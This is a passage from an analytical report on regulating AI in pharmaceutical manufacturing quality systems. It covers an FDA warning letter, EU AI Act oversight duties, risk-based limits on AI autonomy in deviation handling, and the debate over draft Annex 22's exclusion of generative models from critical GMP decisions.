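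The firm had many ordinary violations too. Investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading door that exposed manufacturing to the outdoors when open. The firm released products without testing them for microbes and relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable. It did not adequately test the identity of ingredients at risk of a kind of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. It also sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. Some of its products were still on the market and unexpired, and FDA asked how the firm would verify that they met specifications.

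FDA would have had ample grounds for a warning letter even if the owner had written every document herself. The agency did not identify an error in any particular AI-written document, and the quality unit was too weak for the case to show what happens when competent staff review AI drafts. The case does show that FDA treats the failure to review such documents as a violation in itself, and that it does not excuse a firm for missing a legal duty because the AI tool's output omitted it.

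### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act is a general law on AI, in force since August 2024, and most of its duties on human oversight apply only to systems classed as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, context and degree of autonomy. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

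These articles do not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. A human-on-the-loop arrangement can comply if the person can really detect problems and intervene. The drug rules are therefore stricter than Article 14 for an individual batch or procedure.

Most QMS tools are probably not high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes two routes into the category, which the European Commission explained in draft guidelines of May 2026. The first covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, under listed EU product-safety laws. This route applies only if a third party must also assess the product or component before it goes on sale, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. The second covers uses in eight listed areas, such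 as employment, education and law enforcement. The listed products include medical devices but not medicines, and manufacturing quality is not one of the eight areas.

| System | Likely class | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation classifier, retrieval or drafting tool, for medicines or devices | Not high-risk | Not applicable |
| Vial inspection in a medicines plant | Not high-risk | Not applicable |
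| Tool that monitors and evaluates technicians' performance | High-risk (employment) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device that needs third-party assessment | High-risk (product) | 2 August 2028 |
| Image inspection of devices on the production line | Probably not high-risk, but less certain | 2 August 2028 if it is |

A device maker has to distinguish the AI in its products from the AI in its QMS. Software that analyzes scans as part of a device may be high-risk. Eglovitch (2026) notes in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* that the Act's duties then apply in addition to the MDR's. A tool that drafts CAPA proposals at the same company is neither a device nor part of one.

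The law is less clear about image inspection of devices. Suppose a camera system checks catheters for cracks. Under Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, systems intended solely for "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations" do not have a safety function. A cracked catheter could injure a patient, so its maker can't rely on that exclusion. Under the draft guidelines, a component can also qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health, whatever its stated purpose. The stronger argument for excluding the camera system is that it is part of the factory, not a component of the catheter. If the Commission or a court rejected that argument, the maker would also have to check whether the third-party assessment condition was met.

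According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement does not affect a system's risk classification under the draft guidelines, because it does not change the system's purpose. A firm that uses AI to score its technicians therefore cannot avoid the high-risk duties by having a manager confirm each score. By the same logic, letting a deviation classifier act without human review does not make it high-risk.

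The dates in the table come from the amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for the eight listed areas by sixteen months and those for products by twelve. It also softened the AI literacy duty, which applies whatever the risk class and so covers even a medicines plant whose only AI is a drafting assistant. The Act had required firms to ensure that staff who work with AI are AI-literate, but firms now have to take measures that support this.

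### Does accountability require a person to do the analysis?

A common argument against autonomous quality decisions is that accountability cannot be delegated. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. The law assigns certain decisions to a quality unit or a QP.
2. Whoever holds that role must be able to answer for the decision, by explaining it to an inspector and bearing the consequences if it was wrong.
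3. Software cannot answer for a decision in this way, because it holds no office and an authority cannot penalise it.
4. Passing the work to someone or something else does not pass on the responsibility.
5. A person can answer only for analysis that they have done or checked themselves.
6. Therefore a person in that role must do or check the analysis behind every reserved decision.

The first four premises are hard to dispute. The quality unit's duties and the QP's certificate support the first, and the second and third follow from what it means to hold a regulated role. FDA explicitly applies the fourth to contractors, which it regards as extensions of the manufacturer, and it told Purolea's owner that she was responsible for her drugs whatever agreements she had with a contract facility. It would be strange if an AI vendor could relieve her of more responsibility than a contract laboratory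 could. These premises establish that the quality unit or the QP remains responsible whatever software the firm uses, but the argument needs the fifth premise to establish who has to do the analysis.

EU law makes the Qualified Person (QP) who certifies a batch responsible for it, but does not require the QP to do the analysis. Annex 16 lists only three things that the QP must personally ensure before certification: that the site's manufacturing licence permits certification, that the firm has met any additional national duties, and that the certification is in the register. The QP is also responsible for another 21 points but may delegate the work, including checking whether the records are complete, whether the test results meet the specification, and whether investigations into the batch have gone far enough to support certification. The European Commission recognises that the QP has to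 rely on the firm's quality system and asks for ongoing assurance that this reliance is "well founded". A QP can therefore lawfully certify a batch based on a sterility test they never saw, done in a laboratory that someone else audited.

The wording of Annex 16 requires a responsible person for each task, but does not require that person to do all of it by hand. The annex allows delegation to "appropriately trained personnel or third parties", and software is neither, so a firm cannot name a model as the holder of a delegated task. But the people who hold these tasks already use instruments and software. An analyst who reports a test result, for example, has usually relied on a machine to measure it.

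A better defence of the accountability argument is that the QP can question a person. If an investigator ruled out a new lot of glass as the cause of the cracks, the QP can ask why. If a model closed the investigation by itself, nobody made that judgement, and any explanation the model generates afterwards may not reflect how it reached the result. The QP would have to rely on test results and monitoring data instead. A firm can collect these fairly easily for a vial classifier, but much less easily for root-cause analysis, where investigators may never learn the true cause. The objection to the accountability argument is therefore strong for narrow tasks with measurable errors and much weaker for open-ended analysis.

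A flaw in a shared model can also cause errors in every similar file at every plant that uses it, whereas one careless investigator affects only some of the files at one plant. A QP who relies on such a model therefore needs stronger evidence that it is reliable than they would need for one colleague's work. They also need enough expertise to question that evidence, and Annex 16 requires QPs to have detailed knowledge of the steps for which they take responsibility.

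The objection is weaker in the United States because § 211.192 requires the quality unit itself to review and approve the records, whereas the EU directive makes the QP responsible for securing a result. Members of the unit can divide the reading and use software to find what matters, but if the unit approved an AI-written procedure that none of them had read, it would commit the same violation that FDA found at Purolea.

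Legal permission to rely on a tool is also not evidence that the tool or its reviewers are good enough. Draft Annex 22 would restrict some models in critical applications regardless of who signs. Under current EU rules, a QP certifying the cracked-vial batch could rely on a trained investigator who used a model to search earlier deviations, if the firm had tested how often the search misses relevant records. An untested model's report that it found no similar cases would not be enough.

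## Deciding by risk how much autonomy to allow

Medicines law reserves approvals, batch certification and some production checks for people, but it lets firms decide how to make many smaller judgements. A firm can choose whether software ranks old records for an investigator, proposes a deviation's grade, or closes a report about a late training form. Regulators expect firms to base that choice on risk. Their guidance mostly links risk to the amount of evidence a firm needs, and the firm has to work out how much autonomy that evidence would justify.

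### Severity, probability and detectability

The usual starting point is EMA's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where medicines regulators and industry agree on technical standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. Some methods add detectability, the ability to discover a hazard. For a cracked vial, the severity is high because a contaminated injection can kill. The probability depends on how often vials crack and reach patients, and the detectability depends on how reliably inspection finds cracks before the vials reach patients.

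Many firms score the three factors from 1 to 5 and multiply them, giving a high detectability score to faults that are hard to find. Suppose a team scores a tool for grading deviations at 5 for severity, 2 for probability and 4 for detectability, which makes 40. The firm's procedure requires a person to confirm every grade if the score exceeds 30. A manager who wants faster closures argues that somebody would notice a wrong grade, so the team lowers the detectability score from 4 to 2. The total falls to 20, below the threshold, although neither the tool nor the plant has changed.

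ICH revised the guideline partly because of this problem. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs staff, lists high subjectivity in risk assessments as one of the four shortcomings that ICH wanted to address. The revised text attributes subjectivity to badly defined risk questions, poorly designed scoring scales and differences in how people perceive hazards. ICH accepts that firms cannot remove it completely, but expects them to base their scores on evidence.

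Under the guideline, assessments should also be more formal as uncertainty, importance and complexity increase. A more formal assessment uses a recognised method, a team from several departments and a separate report. A new AI tool tends to rate high on uncertainty even when its task is modest, because nobody at the plant yet knows how it fails. ICH does not accept a shortage of resources as a reason for a less formal assessment. This restriction is relevant to AI tools because firms often want them to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

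Q9(R1) allows decisions that follow a fixed rule without a new risk assessment each time. The 3% reject limit on the vial line is such a rule. Software can apply it without much controversy because people examined the risk when they set the limit. A trained classifier, however, separates "minor" from "major" using parameters that nobody wrote or approved one by one, so test results have to replace the understanding that people normally have of a rule.

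Under the same guideline, a firm should not use risk management to justify a practice that regulations or guidance would otherwise make unacceptable. No risk score allows software to certify a batch in place of a Qualified Person. If draft Annex 22 takes effect and still excludes some model types from critical applications, a low score would not permit their use there either.

### Model influence and decision consequence

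FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance, proposes a method specifically for AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. These decisions include what manufacturers do to comply with CGMP as well as FDA's own rulings. The draft excludes drug discovery, and it excludes AI used for operational efficiency, such as in internal workflows, as long as the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A deviation-grading tool serves an internal workflow, but a wrong grade can affect drug quality, so the efficiency exclusion probably does not apply.

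The method has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model does and what other evidence people will use with it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

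Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the answer were wrong. The firm rates them independently, and model risk rises with either one. FDA wants the consequence rated from the question alone, regardless of how the firm uses the model. Otherwise a team could count the same safeguard twice, once to lower the influence and again to lower the consequence.

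In FDA's manufacturing example, which is close to the vial line, a firm wants an AI system to check by image whether every vial of an injectable drug meets the fill volume specification. The consequence of a wrong decision is high, because volume is a critical quality attribute and a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the firm also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium. In the draft's clinical example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so the influence, consequence and model risk are all high.

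The "low" rating for model influence in the fill-volume example is open to question. Testing a sample would reveal that a filling machine had underfilled the whole batch, but it is unlikely to find isolated faults. If the camera wrongly accepts 10 underfilled vials in a batch of 20,000 and the laboratory measures 50 at random, the chance that the sample contains any of the 10 is about 2.5%. For those vials, the model's answer is practically the only evidence. The model's influence is therefore low if the question is about the whole batch and high if it is about each vial, and FDA's wording ("Do vials of Drug B meet established fill volume specifications?") could mean either.

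The risk rating then determines how much evidence the firm needs. Under the draft, high-risk models need stricter acceptance criteria and fuller documentation, while FDA may ask for very little about some low-risk ones. The firm should test the model on data that it did not use for development and report performance with confidence intervals. If a person works with the model, the firm should evaluate how the two perform together. If the evidence falls short at step 7, the firm can collect more, add controls, change the model, or reject or narrow the use. It can also reduce the model's influence by basing the decision partly on other evidence, which in a quality system usually means giving the model less autonomy.

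The guidance is apparently still a draft. FDA's page labels it "Not for implementation", and FDA's entry in the US health department's guidance database also calls it a draft. The commissioner and the chief AI officer have left the agency. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports uncertainty about how fast the agency will advance its AI plans, although the acting commissioner calls AI a top priority. Even a final version would not be binding. A firm can use the method now but cannot claim that following it satisfies a requirement.

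### High process risk in device makers' software

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is final guidance for device makers and explicitly covers AI tools. It replaced a version from September 2025. The maker examines each function of the software separately, because one product may both store records and decide whether parts are acceptable. A function poses a high process risk if its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Testing of such functions should match the possible harm to the patient, and may include scripted tests with written steps and expected results. Testing of all other functions should match the risk to the process, and informal exploratory testing may be enough.

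A power cut may be improbable on any given day, but a maker can foresee one over the life of the system, so a "foreseeable" failure need not be likely. This standard differs from Q9(R1), which combines severity with probability. RAPS reports that commenters on an earlier draft asked FDA to follow the Q9 definitions more closely.

FDA generally rates a function as high risk if it determines whether a product is acceptable "with limited or no additional human awareness or review". Software that routes CAPAs or logs complaints is generally not high risk. In one example from the guidance, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. The manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate because that person should reject a wrong delivery. In a second, otherwise identical example, the software also does the checking, and the risk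 is high.

A person's involvement does not always lower the risk rating, though. Another of FDA's examples is a system for managing nonconformances (deviations) that prompts the user to consider a correction or removal when the affected product has already left the manufacturer's control. FDA rates this function high risk even though the user makes the decision, because without the prompt a necessary recall might never start. It also rates an analytics tool's data connections high risk, because a faulty connection could hide a quality trend. In both cases the software fails by omitting something, so a reviewer sees nothing to correct.

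### One model, three uses

Suppose a plant that fills sterile injectable medicines buys a model that scores how closely a new deviation report resembles each closed record. The plant could use the scores to retrieve similar cases, to propose a risk class based on the grades of the closest matches, or to automatically close any report classed as "minor". Each use helps decide whether the deviation needs a full investigation. The three uses differ only in how much the model influences that decision. The consequence of a wrong decision is high in all of them, because skipping a necessary investigation could let a contaminated batch reach patients.

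| Use | Model influence | Model risk | Autonomy the plant could allow | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve similar closed cases | Low, if investigators also search by other means | Medium | The search runs by itself; people judge the results | Share of known related records that the model finds |
| Propose a risk class | Medium, if specialists read the original report | Medium to high | The grade takes effect only when a specialist selects it | Serious cases missed by specialists with and without the model |
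| Close minor cases without review | High | High | None for deviations that could affect a product | An upper limit on serious cases among the closures |

FDA's draft does not specify how to rate every combination, so the middle row is a judgement. The other two rows follow the draft's examples, in which high consequence with low influence is medium risk and high consequence with high influence is high risk.

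To test retrieval, the plant could take 200 links that past investigators made between related deviations and count how many the model finds among its first ten results. If it finds 170, it misses roughly one in seven, so investigators must keep searching by other means. If they stop because the tool is convenient, its influence rises even though the software hasn't changed, and the plant's rating is out of date.

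To test the proposed class, the plant could use 1,000 past deviations, of which a panel has judged 50 to be serious. Suppose specialists working alone miss 3 of the 50, while the model grades 5 of them as minor. If specialists who see the model's proposals correct 4 of its 5 errors and make no new ones, only 1 serious case gets through, and the tool has helped. If they correct just 1, then 4 get through, and the plant was better off without the tool. The model's own accuracy is the same in both outcomes. (Differences this small could easily be chance, so a real test would need more than 50 serious cases.)

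The plant can lower the consequence of automatic closure only by using facts that do not come from the model. It cannot rely on the software closing only minor cases, because the model itself classifies cases as minor, and the closures that matter are those it misclassifies. The plant might instead restrict closure to late training forms and similar reports, and have a fixed rule send everything else to a specialist, including any report that mentions a batch, a sterile area or production equipment. In the United States it would need such a restriction anyway, because the quality unit must review production records and the firm must investigate unexplained discrepancies.

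Within that narrow group, the plant still has to show that serious cases are rare. If specialists independently review 300 reports that the model would have closed and find no serious case, the plant can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need to review about 3,000 such reports and find no serious case. A plant with forty new deviations a day might collect that many reports within a year, but one with forty a month would need more than six years. A small plant may therefore never have enough evidence of its own to justify automatic closure at that standard.

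A device maker applying FDA's software guidance would probably rank these uses in a similar order. Closing cases that might involve unsafe product would be high risk, while grading cases might be intermediate if a specialist checks the grade. Retrieval would probably not be high risk if it only saves investigators time, but it could be high risk if the maker relies on it to notice recurring safety problems.

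### Whether people can undo an error in time

Influence and consequence do not fully capture how quickly an error causes harm or whether anyone can still prevent it. A wrong grade is easy to correct while the batch is in quarantine. Once the vials have shipped, the firm can recall unused ones but cannot undo injections already given. A plant that ships within days therefore needs to be more cautious about wrong grades than one that holds stock for a month.

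The harm has to be reversible, which is not always the same as the action being reversible. The inspection machine's wrong rejections are permanent but trivial, while a wrong acceptance could be fatal, and people can reverse it only until shipment.

A firm can test whether checking outputs afterwards gives enough protection by comparing how long an output takes to have an irreversible effect with how long staff take to discover that it was wrong. Suppose batches ship ten days after filling, and specialists check a sample of automatic closures at the end of each month. If the software wrongly closes a serious deviation on the 2nd, staff may not notice until the 30th, long after the batch has shipped. The monthly check would help the firm improve the model, but the firm should treat it as almost no protection for that batch. A weekly check could reveal the error in time if the sample included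 that deviation.

Speed also affects how many errors build up before anyone reacts. A tired specialist might misgrade a dozen reports in a shift, while software with a faulty update could misgrade every open file within minutes. A limit on how many cases the software may close between two human checks would contain that damage, and the plant can set the limit without knowing what will go wrong.

### Grading independence directly

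FDA's device centre is considering a scale that would rate medical devices that use generative AI partly by their autonomy. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes the August 2026 discussion paper. One axis of the scale is how independently the device acts, from giving information without recommending anything to taking clinical action by itself. The other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. The centre is taking comments until 19 October 2026. The scale concerns devices used in patient care, not software in a plant's QMS.

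The three uses of the deviation model would still fit it fairly well, since retrieval gives information, proposing a class is a recommendation, and closure is an action. On the older ten-level scale for decision selection, retrieval leaves the grading decision at level 1, proposing a class is level 4 or 5, and automatic closure is level 7 or higher.

However, a tool with little independence can still have a lot of influence. If it only displays a grade, but specialists read nothing else, it has as much influence as if it recorded the grade itself. The credit scores in the SCHUFA case worked in much the same way. A firm that limited only what its software may do, without checking how much people rely on it, would miss this influence.

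### Weak points of the method

A team can get the result it wants through the wording of the question as well as through subjective scores. If it asks "Does this deviation need a full investigation?", the consequence is high, but if it asks "Which closure form should this file use?", the consequence looks administrative, even though the software does the same thing with the file. FDA's instruction to rate the consequence from the question alone does not prevent this, because the team writes the question.

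A firm can make this harder by fixing its scales and cut-offs before anyone proposes a particular tool, and by having someone who does not benefit from faster closures do the rating. It can also require data for any score that lowers the risk. In the earlier example, the team changed detectability from 4 to 2 because somebody would "surely notice" a wrong grade. The firm could test that claim by planting wrong grades and counting how many are reported. If changing a single score by one point would alter the permitted autonomy, the assessment is inconclusive and the stricter option is safer. An inspector may well ask about the assessment. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's webinar notice, lists among the likely questions which decisions the AI influences and how the firm demonstrates that its controls are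 proportionate to risk.

Risk assessments also tend to cover one decision at a time, which hides the effect of volume. Suppose the plant with forty deviations a day, or about 10,000 a year, lets software close 6,000 of them. If 1 closure in 1,000 is a serious case, the software closes about 6 serious deviations a year that nobody has read. If the plant had relied on the smaller test, with 300 clean reports, the true figure could be as high as 60. Few quality managers would agree to ignore 60 serious deviations a year, even though each closure looks low-risk. The firm should therefore rate the number of errors it expects in a year across all its sites, as well as the risk of a single one.

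Software that grades every report correctly can still miss a trend across reports. Thirty reports of slightly chipped glass may each be graded as minor, but together show that a supplier's moulds are wearing out. A person who read all thirty might notice the pattern, but software that closes each file separately will not detect it. The firm therefore needs a separate trend analysis that includes the automatically closed reports. FDA also rates missed trends as a high-risk failure for device makers.

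The most common error may be to count human review as reducing risk without testing whether it does. In FDA's restocking example, the rating falls from high to intermediate because a qualified person "should" reject wrong materials, but the example gives no figure for how often that person does so. It may be safe to assume that a reviewer will catch errors when checking a label against an order, which is a simple task. That assumption is much less safe when the reviewer has to find an invented event in a fluent deviation narrative. The draft AI guidance is stricter than the software guidance because it calls for testing the person and the model together.

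Under FDA's definition, a model's influence falls when other evidence contributes to the answer, so human review lowers it only if the reviewer adds evidence. A laboratory measurement of fill volume adds evidence, and so does a specialist who reads the operator's report and the equipment log. The model's influence remains high if the specialist reads only its summary before signing, because that adds no evidence. Until a firm has counted how many of the model's errors its reviewers correct, it is prudent to rate the model's influence as if nobody reviewed its output.

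## Should generative AI be barred from critical decisions?

Draft Annex 22 to the EU GMP guide would bar several kinds of AI model from critical applications because of how the models work, regardless of a firm's risk assessment.

### What the draft allows

Neary (2026), in the Irish medicines regulator's slides *General Regulatory Update*, reports that EU inspectors began considering AI while revising Annex 11 and then gave it a separate annex. EMA's inspectors' group drafted the new annex with PIC/S, a cooperation scheme between medicines inspectorates inside and outside the EU. Drapeau (2026), in the trade-press opinion article *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, adds that FDA and the British regulator took part as observers.

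PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models that learned their task from data and are used in critical applications, meaning those with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, with parameters frozen during use, and deterministic, so that identical inputs give identical outputs. Models that keep learning in use, or whose output may vary for the same input, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft also excludes generative AI and large language models by name.

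The draft calls a model "probabilistic" only if the same input can produce different outputs. A language model that picks each piece of text by a random draw is probabilistic in this sense. A classifier that returns "cracked, 0.91" is deterministic if it always returns that result for the same image, even though it computes a probability.

| System in a medicines plant | Position under the draft |
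|---|---|
| Frozen image classifier that accepts or rejects vials | Allowed in critical use if it passes the required tests |
| The same classifier, retraining itself on each day's images | Not allowed in critical use |
| Language model that proposes a deviation's risk grade | Not allowed if grading counts as critical |
| Language model that drafts slides for a refresher course | Allowed, with a qualified person responsible for the output |
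| Agent built on a language model | Not mentioned; presumably the same as the model inside it |

The draft annex makes qualified and trained staff responsible for ensuring that generative AI outputs in non-critical work suit the intended use. Its other principles are optional for such work.

Much therefore depends on "direct impact", which the draft does not define. If a language model drafting the narrative for the cracked-vial deviation invents a line stoppage, the false event may enter a GMP record and damage data integrity. The firm could argue that the model's impact is only indirect because a specialist corrects the text before it becomes a record, but the safer reading is that human review does not lift the exclusion. The annex applies only to critical applications, yet it includes duties for cases where a model merely gives input to a human operator's decision. Those duties would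 have no purpose if a person's involvement made a use non-critical.

### The controls that a language model strains

The draft bases its exclusion of language models only on its requirement for deterministic output. Its other clauses, which Drapeau applies to a generative system, support the exclusion better.

The strictest of these concern test data. The firm must not use a model's test data to develop or train it. It can collect the test data after training has ended, or set the data aside beforehand in a store with controlled access, an audit trail and no copies elsewhere. Staff who have had access to the test data should not work on training the same model. If the firm cannot separate these roles, someone who has had access may work on training only when paired with a colleague who has not. The firm also records which data it used for testing, when and how many times.

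A plant that buys a language model did not assemble the training text and usually can't inspect it. Drapeau argues that the plant therefore can't show that the training text excluded its test cases or documents much like them. Suppose the plant tests the model on 100 published deviations, 40 of which were in the training text. If the model reproduces the right grade for all 40 and grades 70% of the other 60 correctly, its measured accuracy is 82%, but its accuracy on new deviations is only 70%.

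The problem is serious, but Drapeau goes too far in calling it "unprovable". Because the draft lets a firm collect test data after training, a plant could keep one version of a model unchanged and test it on deviations that staff wrote up after its release. If 1 deviation in 20 is serious, a plant with 40 deviations a day would collect 50 serious cases in about five weeks, but a plant with 40 a month would need 25 months. By then the supplier may well have withdrawn that version, and the plant would have to start collecting again for a new one.

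The draft also requires a firm to record, during testing, which features of the data contributed to a decision, and to review them before approving the results. It suggests heat maps, SHAP (which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction) and LIME (which fits a simpler model around a single prediction). On the vial line, a heat map might show that the classifier responds to a reflection that appeared in most of the training photographs of cracked vials. Such a classifier could pass its test but fail when someone changes the lamps.

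A language model's own explanation may not reflect how it reached a grade, and Drapeau argues that a plausible explanation can be worse than none if people trust it. SHAP and LIME do not rely on the model's own explanation. The draft's glossary describes both as model-agnostic and lists text among the data that SHAP can handle. Similarly, a plant could delete one sentence at a time from a deviation report and see which deletions change the proposed grade. This works because the output is one of three words. A two-page root-cause narrative has no single result to trace back to the input, and deleting one input sentence may change the whole text.

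Confidence scores raise a similar difficulty. Under the draft, the system would log a score for each classification during testing, where applicable, and the firm would consider an "undecided" result when the score is very low. This helps only if the scores track accuracy, so that about nine in ten vials scored near 0.9 are classified correctly. A language model's probabilities describe which text is likely to come next. "The line stopped at 02:10" may be highly probable because deviation reports often contain such sentences, whether or not the line stopped. Drapeau notes that fluent, high-probability text can be entirely wrong. For a closed list of grades, though, a plant can check whether the scores track accuracy by comparing them with an expert panel's grades on past cases.

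All three controls are hardest to apply to open-ended text. A language model that chooses from a fixed list comes much closer to meeting them, but the draft excludes it just as strictly. In both uses, a supplier may also change a hosted model without the plant's knowledge, while the draft's change-control clause relies on the plant knowing about the change.

### Why repeatable output is not enough

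Determinism is useful because an investigator can rerun a file and reproduce an error, and a case that passes a test today will pass it tomorrow on the same model. But repeatable results can still be wrong, like those of a thermometer that always reads two degrees low.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European client that had built a tool to classify deviations. The tool sent every classification to the quality team for approval, and each one looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared sites during a periodic review, they found that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low, although some should have been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products. The misrated site did packaging, so its reports lacked words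 such as "sterile" that had signalled high risk in training.

Bhandari gives no figures and does not say what kind of model it was. But the failure did not depend on random output. A frozen, deterministic classifier with the same training would have under-rated the same deviations every time, and it could have met both of the draft's conditions on model type. Other clauses in the draft might have prevented the failure, because they require the firm to describe all common and rare variations in the input and to test subgroups such as individual sites.

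Another limit of deterministic models is that they guarantee identical output only for identical input. Two operators who see the same crack will describe it differently. One may write "hairline crack near the neck" and the other "neck of vial fractured, very fine", and a deterministic model may grade the two reports differently. For free text, a plant needs to know how well the model performs across the whole range of wordings, which only a large and varied test can show.

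Engineers can remove most of the randomness from a language model by having the software always choose the most probable next piece of text instead of drawing one at random. The same request should then return the same answer. Small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can still change the text occasionally, and a firm can control these differences better on its own hardware than on a supplier's.

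It is unclear whether such a model would satisfy the draft. It may meet the definition of deterministic output, and the draft introduces the exclusion of language models with "Following the above", which suggests that the exclusion is only a consequence of that definition. But the same sentence names language models without an exception for repeatable settings. A firm that relied on meeting the definition would be taking a considerable risk at inspection.

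The setting addresses only part of the concern. It lets people reproduce an invented line stoppage but does not keep the model from inventing one. The training text remains just as hard to inspect, and the model's explanations and probabilities are no more trustworthy.

Random errors can be easier to manage than repeatable ones. Suppose a model has an independent 10% chance of misgrading a report on each run. If the plant runs it three times and takes the majority grade, the error rate falls to about 3%. A repeatable model that is wrong on 10% of reports stays at 10% however often the plant runs it. The real gain from voting would be smaller, because a model that misgrades a report once will often misgrade it again. Disagreement between runs also gives a reviewer a reason to look closely, and a repeatable setting removes that signal.

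### Variable assays and variable people

The main argument against the exclusion is that GMP has never required everything in a plant to be deterministic. Drapeau gives the example of a cell-based potency assay, which tests how strongly a medicine acts on living cells and whose results vary from run to run. Laboratories manage this by measuring the variation, setting acceptance criteria in advance, checking on the day that the set-up performs properly, and monitoring the results over time.

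People vary even more. The same specialist may grade similar deviations differently from day to day, and firms respond with procedures, training, monitoring and a named person accountable for the decision. Drapeau would treat a language model the same way and test it together with its user. He bases this on the aseptic process simulation, in which operators fill a nutrient medium instead of the product and perform all their usual interventions. If the simulation fails, the room, the process and the people have failed as a combination. A firm would similarly qualify one person to use one version of one system for one task, and reassess the qualification when any of these changed.

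The comparison with assays holds for only some outputs. Three potency results of 96, 103 and 101 can be averaged, and the average of 100 is a better estimate than any single result. Laboratories can also test a reference sample of known potency. If a language model writes three narratives and one contains an invented stoppage, the narratives cannot be averaged, and there is no reference narrative to check them against. The comparison works much better for a proposed risk grade, because a panel can supply the reference answers.

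Comparing a model with people is difficult because data are lacking. The draft requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the firm has to know how well its people perform now. Drapeau believes that most organisations have never measured this. He offers no survey to support that, but if he is right, few plants can say whether a language model is at least as consistent as their specialists. A plant could get a first estimate of its specialists' consistency by having a second specialist regrade a few hundred closed deviations without seeing the original grades.

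Drapeau also argues that the draft already contains the solution, because it calls for more monitoring and recording of the human operator where a firm has tested the model less. The draft does call for this, but only for models it allows in critical uses, so extending the requirement to language models would be a new policy. That policy would also rely most on reviewers where the output is hardest to check. Drapeau concedes that a reviewer sees a finished text with no reliable trace of how the model produced it.

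A rule based on model type also ignores differences between tasks within critical work. Drapeau stresses that evidence that a model can "retrieve and summarise related closed deviations" is no evidence that it can "determine the probable root cause". The rule would bar a language model that had outperformed the permitted classifier at the same grading task on the same test cases, which is hard to justify on grounds of patient safety. FDA's draft method for AI in regulatory decisions avoids that result because it rates the use and does not exclude models by type.

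A fixed rule is still easier to enforce than a risk assessment. An inspector can establish within minutes that a tool runs on a language model, whereas a team can steer a risk assessment towards the result it wants. While evidence is scarce, that is a good reason to keep generated root causes and investigation conclusions out of critical decisions. It is a much weaker reason to exclude a fixed version of a language model that picks one of three grades and has passed the tests a classifier would have to pass. A rule based on whether outputs are open-ended or closed would fit the draft's controls better than the present rule based on model type, and an inspector could apply it almost as easily.

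### The consultation and the workshop

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's notes of a February meeting with industry associations (EMA, 2026). Paris reports that one of the main themes was that the annex should not prohibit particular technologies outright. At the February meeting, the associations asked regulators to allow generative AI and language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they were listening and had no position yet.

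By May the drafters were considering a change. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, O'Connell (2026) interviewed Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group. Cuddy said the drafters had to decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models and focus instead on a model's impact on quality and patients and on how firms can reduce the risks. He did not say they would make this change. Commenters had also asked for a section on training data and bias. The draft has two sections on test data but none on training data, which is odd given what went wrong for Bhandari's client.

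EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page, experts gave their opinions in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed them in a closed session on the second. The workshop was mainly about guardrails, which are controls around a model that prevent, detect or contain its errors. For example, software could reject a deviation narrative that cites a log entry that does not exist.

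EMA asked for evidence on how far guardrails can reliably deal with hallucinations and fabricated data, what should happen when they fail, and how they can stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, and what human oversight a plant would still need with them in place. Most of these questions are as relevant to a firm choosing a tool as to the drafters.

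EMA invited academics, regulators and industry-nominated experts to its Annex 22 workshop. But EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists people from industry associations as leads on all six topics, including the limits of risk-based control. The associations' members would gain from a softer rule, but they also know the practical constraints better than most academics, so their input is worth having. The drafters would still need to use actual results to test any claim that guardrails work. EMA expects the workshop to produce a report, which does not appear to be public yet.

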